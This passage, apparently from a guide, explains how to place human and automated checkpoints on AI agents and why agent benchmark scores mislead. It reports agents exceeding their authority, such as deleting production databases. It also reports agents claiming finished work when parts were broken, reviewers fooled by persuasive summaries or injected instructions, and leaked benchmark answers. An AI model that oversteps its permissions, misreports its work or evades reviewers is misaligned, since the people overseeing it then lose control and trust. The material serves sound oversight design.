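2. It sends every other action to the reviewer, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to allow something harmful, and the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions.
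3. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking.
4. If that first check flags the action, the same model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
5. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to a person.

Such a reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, while the full process blocked 0.4%. Of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the quick check alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

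If the refund agent takes 4,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, a reviewer with the same error rates as the full process would block about eight of the harmful actions and 16 of the 3,990 harmless ones. Two thirds of its blocks would be mistakes, even though it would block only one harmless action in 250. An employee who had to check every block could soon get used to overruling the reviewer.

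The 17% is also imprecise because it represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for a tidy-up has not necessarily agreed to a deletion.

OpenAI's figures for the equivalent feature in Codex are broadly similar. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the feature approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves, and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. The 0.9% of user-approved requests that it denied may include some correct denials, since users sometimes approve harmful requests. OpenAI warns that the feature does not guarantee security.

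Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, all using instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's reviewer. But Claude models with no reviewer already resisted nearly all of these attacks, with only 0.09% succeeding, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

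A reviewer that reads only the text of a command can also miss what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026) describe a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how each project defines "clean". They built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated environment and examines the effects. Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 tasks with this reviewer, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Payments are harder to test this way, but the harness could still show the reviewer the amount and recipient that the payment tool would actually use.

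### Why an independent test found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of auto mode on 128 requests, run soon after its launch. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, whereas Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%. Ji and colleagues say the two figures describe different workloads and do not contradict each other.

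Part of the difference arises because the reviewer did not check every action. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the reviewer because they were file edits inside the project. But among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

The choice of cases matters more. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already recognized each one as wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote ambiguous requests that had a clear goal but left open which items the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable.

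In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The reviewers still missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The best explanation so far is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer.

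Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Both kinds of error fell sharply, as the last two rows below show.

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% |
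| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Overreach on ambiguous requests | 81% (70% of those reviewed) | 32% of those reviewed |
| Yang and colleagues, November | The same requests, three newer products | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | The same actions, with the rules written down | 8–26% | 2–3% |

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. Results did not improve in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the number of harmful actions missed fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. The number of harmless actions wrongly blocked, in a separate set of 224, rose from 23 to 134.

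The written rules helped the agents as well as the reviewers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, and a company's own rules will have gaps. For instance, the retailer has written down its 30-day limit, but it may not have written down that staff never give the same customer two goodwill refunds in a month. An automated reviewer would then have no reason to block the second refund.

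A person can have an advantage here. The user who asked for the deletion knew whose files they meant, so they could have refused the approval request, provided they read it. An employee who approves refunds for strangers has less of this knowledge, though an experienced one will know many of the shop's unwritten rules.

### High-stakes changes

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make agents safe. But he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

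Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and *Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's current documentation, recommends manual approval for "Sensitive work, unfamiliar code". This advice assumes a reviewer who reads each request, unlike the testers who refused only one in 20 dangerous commands after seeing 50 prompts.

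## Sorting an agent's actions and placing the checkpoints

Reviewers have limited attention, so a company has to decide which of an agent's actions need it. The company can list everything the agent can do, rate each action by the harm a mistake would cause, and assign it one of four settings: run freely, run and notify an employee, wait for approval, or never run.

### Listing and rating the actions

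A list of tools is a good start but too coarse. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program run on a company's servers. Two copies may be sensible, but zero takes the service offline. The refund agent's payment tool can likewise pay €15 or €1,500, so the retailer should list small and large refunds as separate actions. Some harmful actions need no special tool. The agent refuses a refund by sending an ordinary email, and a wrong refusal costs the customer money the retailer owes them.

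OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* suggests rating each tool low, medium or high, depending on whether it only reads data, whether someone can reverse its effects, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses only reversibility and impact. Another useful factor is who bears the harm. A wrong refund costs the retailer money and shows up in its accounts, but the retailer may never hear about a customer who loses money because the agent wrongly refused a refund.

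People will disagree about the ratings. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, each of whom labeled 125 actions of a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for employees, but the retailer could easily run the same check by having someone from finance and someone from customer service rate the list separately.

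### Settings that vary by environment

Podala Narasimha's table of settings is for agents that manage servers. Developers try out changes in development, test them in staging, and serve real customers from production.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Runs freely | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Propose (draft a change) | Runs freely | Runs freely | Runs freely, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
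| Act (make a change) | Runs freely | Runs and notifies | Waits for approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Never |

Under these settings, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have needed approval even in staging. The production system would also have rejected the deletion, regardless of which environment the agent or its reviewer thought it was working in. This works only if the receiving system enforces the rule, because an agent with a powerful token can bypass its own harness. The table is a design proposal, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works.

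For the refund agent, development might use invented orders, and staging might use copies of real orders with a payment system that moves no money.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Who bears a mistake | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order in question, check identity | Nothing to undo | Customer | Runs freely | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Read unrelated customers' orders | No | Other customers | Runs freely | Never | Never |
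| Email a refusal | Yes, if the customer complains | Customer | Runs freely | Runs and notifies | Runs and notifies |
| Refund up to €50 | Rarely | Retailer | Runs freely | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Refund over €50 and up to €200 | Rarely | Retailer | Runs freely | Runs and notifies | Runs and notifies |
| Refund over €200 | Rarely | Retailer | Runs freely | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
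| Refund more than the customer paid, or to another card | Rarely | Retailer | Never | Never | Never |

A notification helps only if the employee can still act on it. The retailer could hold refunds between €50 and €200 for an hour before paying them, which would give the employee time to cancel.

The order in which the harness applies the rules also matters. Huang and Zhou apply prohibitions first, then permissions, and send any action that neither covers to an employee. A €20 refund to a different card fits both the permission for small refunds and the ban on refunds to other cards, so the ban has to take precedence.

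Making most actions wait for approval only postpones the decisions. In Yan's simulated day of 18 assistant actions, 35 participants set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then blocked only 40% of the actions that exceeded the task, compared with 60% among people who decided on each action individually. Most of the overreach went through because participants approved it when asked. The few "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to review them.

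The groups were small, and Yan added some people to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap is still a good reason to decide in advance how to handle as many actions as possible.

### Before, after, or on a warning sign

Requiring approval before an agent acts can prevent irreversible harm. IMDA recommends it for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and developers want it in similar cases. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. Approval also causes delays and, if requests are frequent, approval fatigue.

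Reviewing actions afterwards delays nobody, and employees can check a sample. If five of each day's 1,000 refunds are wrong and an employee checks 40 at random, they will find a wrong one about once every five days. Sampling is a poor way to recover a particular payment, but it can reveal a mistake that the agent keeps making. Reviewing afterwards also requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

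The third option is to involve a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI suggests doing so when an agent exceeds a retry limit, for instance after several failed attempts to understand a customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument, in a response to a US government consultation, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. For the refund agent, warning signs might include a customer's third claim in a month or a second failed identity check.

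This takes the least attention, but it lets through any harmful action that triggers no warning. The agent's own account of its work is a poor source of warnings. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The retailer should therefore base its warnings on order and payment records.

Most companies will need all three. The retailer can approve large refunds beforehand, sample small ones afterwards, and escalate a small one when the customer's history looks odd.

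In long tasks, the timing of a check also affects how much work an error wastes. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, 45% of runs will contain an error by the end. A check after step 15 finds errors from the first half before the agent builds another 15 steps on them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimize the expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

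That experiment measured time and preference, and people could repair the mistakes in it, so it provides little evidence about preventing irreversible harm. In a four-step refund case, the obvious place for a check is just before the payment, because the earlier steps only read data.

### Approving plans and single actions

One approval can cover a whole plan. Suppose a retailer wants to refund €60 to each of the 300 buyers of a faulty kettle. An employee could approve the list of orders and the €18,000 total once, instead of clicking through 300 requests. People may also read plans more carefully than single permission prompts, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often. But an error in the approved plan can affect all 300 refunds.

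A plan limits the agent only if software checks each action against it. The payment tool should pay only the orders on the list, at the listed amounts, and return anything else to the employee. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted a check-in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

For a single action, Podala Narasimha proposes tying the approval to the exact request. The software uses the tool's name and the request's details to compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. Before the action runs, it computes the hash again and compares the two. If an employee approves €240 for order 4417 and the agent then requests €420, the codes differ and the payment does not go through.

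The approval should also expire. An employee might approve a refund on Monday, and a colleague might issue the same refund by phone on Tuesday. If the agent used Monday's approval on Wednesday, the retailer would pay twice. The payment tool should also accept each approval only once, because the agent could otherwise send an identical request twice before the approval expires.

Sometimes the employee wants to change the request. The Singapore Consensus describes two kinds of checkpoint in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one where a person confirms the action and one where control returns to the person, who can change the details or add information. If an employee cuts a €240 refund to €140, the approval must cover only the new amount.

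### Limits, automatic stops and narrow credentials

Limits on an agent work even when no one is watching. Podala Narasimha recommends capping an agent's tool calls, changes and spending, and adding a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and passes the case to a person after repeated failures or refusals. He considers a runaway loop the most likely harm because it can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program when the real problem is in a database elsewhere.

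Suppose the refund agent normally pays about €40 per request, or roughly €1,700 an hour around the clock. The retailer sets a cap of €5,000 an hour, after which payments stop until an employee restarts them. If a fault makes the agent pay €200 on every request, it will spend about €8,300 an hour and reach the cap after 36 minutes. The loss stays near €5,000 even if the fault occurs at three in the morning. Five wrong €60 refunds a day would not trigger the cap, however, so the retailer still needs sampling.

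Limits should also apply to totals per customer. Three €190 refunds to one customer each fall below the €200 threshold but add up to €570. The payment system has to track these totals because the agent may handle the requests in separate sessions, without any record of the earlier ones.

A company also needs a way to stop an agent completely. Podala Narasimha describes a single action, rehearsed in advance, that revokes the agent's credentials, shuts it down and cuts its network access. Revoking the credentials matters most, because without them the agent can do little even if it keeps running.

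Narrow credentials make some approvals unnecessary. If the refund agent's payment key works only for refunds to the card that paid for the order, nobody has to check where each refund goes. In July 2025, the coding platform Replit's agent deleted a production database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the deletion to broad access, because the agent's settings let it write to production during a development task.

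Restrictions take upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools so they cannot do damage, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. If the retailer starts offering store credit, the narrow payment key will not cover it. There will be pressure to replace the key with a broader one, but adding a second narrow key would be safer.

### What the reviewer should see

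Many approval requests do not show what the approved action will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, approving a routine-looking setup command allows any code in its script to run.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an approval screen should have these elements:

- a plain-language summary of the action
- a signal showing how easily someone could undo it
- buttons to approve, reject or modify it
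- a panel with the agent's reasoning and earlier steps
- a statement of what happens if nobody answers, which should be that the agent pauses

Reviewers should be cautious about the agent's reasoning, because a mistaken or manipulated agent can give a convincing reason for a harmful action. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers. The amount, recipient and history should therefore come from the retailer's own records. Podala Narasimha also suggests a dry run that shows exactly what would change.

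Hossain and colleagues tested how much the screen's content matters. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

The study's 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, with 20 people using each of four versions of the approval screen.

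| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

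The last version quoted the user's instruction, showed the exact action, and stated the combined effect of the steps so far in one place, with links to the evidence. For the auditor's file, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them. It left the reviewer to judge whether sending the file would break the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with the organized version and seven of 30 with the log. Reviewers also refused slightly more harmless requests as the screens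 became fuller, and the fuller screens took about twice as long to read as the short description.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the screen as an automatic gate, with no person involved. It tracked where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rule or that it had too little evidence to judge. Across 240 runs with an attack, two small models carried out 110 unauthorized actions without the gate and 13 with it. With the gate, the models completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. But the gate needs good records. In a test with partial records, one of the models completed only 77% of its harmless tasks.

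This suggests that the retailer could have the payment tool add up a customer's refunds and enforce the limit, since that is arithmetic. Deciding whether a photograph shows a broken kettle or a dirty one takes judgment, so an employee could do that with the order, the rule and the customer's total on the screen.

Salerno and colleagues add that a reviewer should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If an employee refuses a €240 refund and the agent is told only that the payment failed, it may try two payments of €120. A "no refund on this order" button would prevent this, provided the payment tool enforces the refusal.

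### How many requests to escalate

Sending more actions to a person can make the outcome worse. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer's reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th on.

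At that capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything. The best setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through under full escalation and 22% under the best setting, which escalated 72% of actions.

Turan assumed the decline in attention instead of measuring it, so the result largely follows from that assumption. About two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in real work. The simulation shows that the best escalation rate can be below 100%, but its percentages don't indicate what rate a company should choose.

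An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending harmless requests until the reviewer tires. In the simulation, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let a harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that escalated 26% withstood the attack until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless requests. A fraudster could try this on the retailer by filing dozens of small, valid claims before a false one.

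Real catch rates allow a rougher calculation. Suppose the retailer grows to 5,000 refund requests a day and the agent takes four actions on each. Of those 20,000 actions, 20 are harmful. An escalation rule sends 400 actions to employees, including 18 of the harmful ones. At two minutes each, the reviews take 13 hours and 20 minutes a day.

If the retailer's employees refused as often as Anthropic's testers did early in a session (17%), they would stop about three of the 18 harmful actions. At the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts (5%), they would stop about one. The rule finds 90% of the harmful actions, but the employees would still approve nearly all of them.

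Now suppose a stricter rule escalates only 40 actions. It will miss some harmful actions that the broader rule escalated, so assume it escalates 12 of the 20. The table also shows a less favorable case, in which it escalates only five.

| Escalated per day | Harmful among them | Reviewing time | Share of harmful requests refused | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18 | 13 h 20 min | 5% | 0.9 |
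| 400 | 18 | 13 h 20 min | 17% | 3.1 |
| 40 | 12 | 1 h 20 min | 17% | 2.0 |
| 40 | 12 | 1 h 20 min | 60% | 7.2 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 h 20 min | 17% | 0.9 |

Escalating fewer actions helps if it keeps reviewers alert, but not by itself. If the refusal rate were 17% in both cases, the broader rule would stop one more harmful action a day and take ten times as many working hours. With 40 requests a day, one employee never reaches the fiftieth prompt, while two employees sharing 400 would spend most of the day beyond it.

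The 60% is close to what Yan measured among people who approved every action. It is optimistic, but there is some reason to expect a higher rate with the short list. Under the stricter rule, 30% of escalated actions are harmful, compared with 4.5% under the broader one, and reviewers did better in studies where harmful requests were common. Nobody has yet varied the share of harmful actions in a single experiment, so the retailer would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

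Even in the best case, about 13 of the 20 harmful actions get through. The retailer has to rely on payment limits, bans and an automated reviewer to deal with those, and it can check a sample of the 360 actions it no longer escalates.

### Spotting and testing a bad checkpoint

Logs usually contain signs that a checkpoint has stopped working. One sign is a near-total approval rate, though the rate has to be compared with the share of requests that are harmful. If 18 of 400 daily requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 95.5%. Employees who approve 99.5% refuse only two requests a day and let through at least 16 harmful ones. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA recommends auditing how often people override the agent.

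Time per decision is another sign. Participants in Yan's study who approved all 18 actions took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, 400 requests take 53 minutes. If the retailer has budgeted 13 hours for reviewing and its employees finish in under an hour, they are not checking order histories. Some requests are simple, so the retailer should look separately at the times for large or unusual refunds.

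Broad standing permissions suggest that people are bypassing the checkpoint. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do nearly anything. Wang and colleagues point out that clicking "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, but current products offer no principled way to narrow them again. The retailer could make every standing permission expire after 30 days, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

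These signs cannot measure how many harmful requests reviewers catch. For that, the retailer can plant harmless test requests, as Anthropic's research vendor did. The retailer could proceed as follows:

1. It copies mistakes that the agent has really made, such as a refund on an order that arrived 45 days ago, and attaches them to invented customers.
2. It marks these cases in the payment system so that approval moves no money and sends no email. Reviewers cannot see the mark.
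3. It spreads them over the day, including late in a shift after many ordinary requests.
4. It records how many planted requests employees refuse, and how many ordinary requests they refuse wrongly.
5. It tells the employee the result soon afterwards.

Employees should know that such tests take place, but not when. The planted requests should be rare, because frequent ones would make employees more alert than usual. Under the broader rule, one for every 100 real requests gives four a day, or 100 in 25 days. If employees refuse 60 of the 100, the true refusal rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Under the stricter rule, even one planted request a day is 2.5% of the total, and gives only about 30 a month. If employees refuse 18 of those, the plausible range is 42% to 75%.

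A poor result is a reason to escalate fewer requests, show employees more useful facts, or replace the approval with a fixed limit. If employees still refuse only 5% of planted requests after those changes, the retailer should set its payment limits as though the agent ran without approval.

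## What agent benchmarks measure and where their scores mislead

If employees refuse few of the harmful refunds they see, the retailer depends mainly on the agent requesting very few. The retailer's first evidence about this is often a vendor's claim such as "90% on τ-bench". τ-bench (tau-bench) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models or agents. In a benchmark for agents, the agent attempts each task in a simulated environment, where mistakes do no damage, and a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. The score is usually the share of attempts that succeed.

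### One customer service task from start to finish

For the retail half of the benchmark, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built an imaginary shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. One of the 115 retail tasks runs like this:

1. A language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, from an instruction the agent cannot see. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.
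2. The agent has the shop's written policy, the tools and Davis's messages. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose.
3. The agent looks up the prices and tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Davis picks the return. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
5. A program compares the shop's database with the expected one, in which the return is the only change. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

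The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 61% on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks.

This grader is fast and needs no human judgment, but it checks little besides the end result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, and still pass. An agent that mixed up the two amounts would also pass, because the program checks only for the digits. When the right response is to refuse a request, the expected database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would match it. The retailer should worry most about identity checks, because a refund leaves the same ledger entry whether or not the agent checked who was asking.

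In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whole conversations from the airline tasks for such violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones.

The tasks are also more clearly specified than real requests. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and reworded the instructions until only one outcome was possible, because the grader accepts only one. Real customers leave out details, and in Yagubyan's experiment, agents were less consistent when requests were vague.

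### Wrong answer keys

Even with this care, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, according to a 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Some tasks had the wrong outcome in the answer key and others were ambiguous. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and accuracy rose in every case.

Suppose a vendor's agent passes 40 of the 50 original tasks, a score of 80%. Only 26 tasks are sound, so at least 14 of the passes were on faulty tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since an agent can handle an ambiguous request sensibly. But an agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and failed the rest because of a bad answer key would score 52%.

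Removing the faulty tasks leaves a test of only 26 tasks. If the agent passes 21 of them, its score is 81%, but its true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be between 62% and 91%.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

For about 18 months, AI companies routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models. In each task, the agent gets the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a real problem report, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests, taken from the project's own fix, check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500.

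In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

To examine the tests, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

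| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests accept only one way of writing the fix | 49 | The tests need a function with a particular name, which the report never mentions |
| The tests check things the report leaves out | 26 | The report describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

OpenAI audited tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of all 500. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws, particularly tests that accept wrong solutions, which a review of failures is unlikely to find.

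If none of the 82 tasks were solvable, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so scores had little room left to rise.

Some of that progress may also have come from leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the report did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score.

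OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact fix for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that answers leaked into the training data, but it does not show how many points each model gained as a result.

OpenAI sells models that compete on such benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But here it was criticizing a test it had built itself, and the tasks are public, so anyone can check its examples.

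In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, saying it was less affected by leaks. In July, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. The 16% figure for Verified is a minimum, so these estimates don't prove that Pro is worse. But they do show that a benchmark needs an audit even when a leading AI company recommends it.

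*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, if one exists. The second score is useful because an agent's result can change a lot once faulty tasks are removed, as the τ-bench airline tasks show.

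### A different harness, different work

A benchmark tests a model inside a particular harness. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks itself, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in February 2026 it made major upgrades to its harness and test environments and to the amount of text a model could use. Scores improved significantly when it reran key models. Because all three changed at once, nobody can tell how much the harness contributed. Still, a deployer that puts the same model into a plainer harness than the vendor's should not expect the same result.

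The setup also determines which shortcuts an agent can take. Epoch deletes each project's later history and blocks internet access so that the agent cannot look up the human fix. A tester who skipped these steps could report a higher score for the same agent. Leaving out tasks that do not run properly may make little difference. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks, and when it checked one small model, excluding the other 16 changed the score by only 0.1 points.

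Benchmark tasks may also differ from the deployer's own, and an overall ranking can hide the mismatch. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's combined index but three points behind on software engineering. A company choosing a coding agent by overall rank would have picked the model that was weaker at coding.

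Even two versions of one benchmark can lead to different choices of model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on an older version and a newer, harder version of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line. SWE-2, a coding model that Cognition sells, came first on the older version with 92.8%, just ahead of Fable 5.1 with 91.4%. But the older version had become too easy to separate the two, and on the newer one SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

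Agents look less capable in tests on real work. In November, Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's index. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses tasks from private code licensed from other firms, in areas such as billing and taxes. Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. Because the code is private, models are unlikely to have seen the answers, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusual task can change the score a lot.

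### What a maintainer would accept

The people who maintain a project may not want an agent's code even if it passes every test. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, set out to measure whether maintainers would accept an agent's change. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for the first version, spending over 40 hours on each task.

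Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

In one task, a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of longer warnings through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output looked the same, so the change would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later redirected the warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there, a flaw the maintainer had said would block the change.

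The grading also deals with some of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. If an agent gives a function a different name, a language model adapts the tests to match, so a correct fix should not fail for that reason. When the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the unrepaired code, where they must fail to show that they detect the bug. Before release, each task's author tries to get the grader to accept a bad solution and to reject a good but unusual one. A retailer could check the tests for its refund agent in the same way.

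In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Its prompts also leave more for the agent to work out. For example, a prompt may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists elsewhere, and a thorough agent should fix both. Scores fell for every model, but by very different amounts.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
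|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
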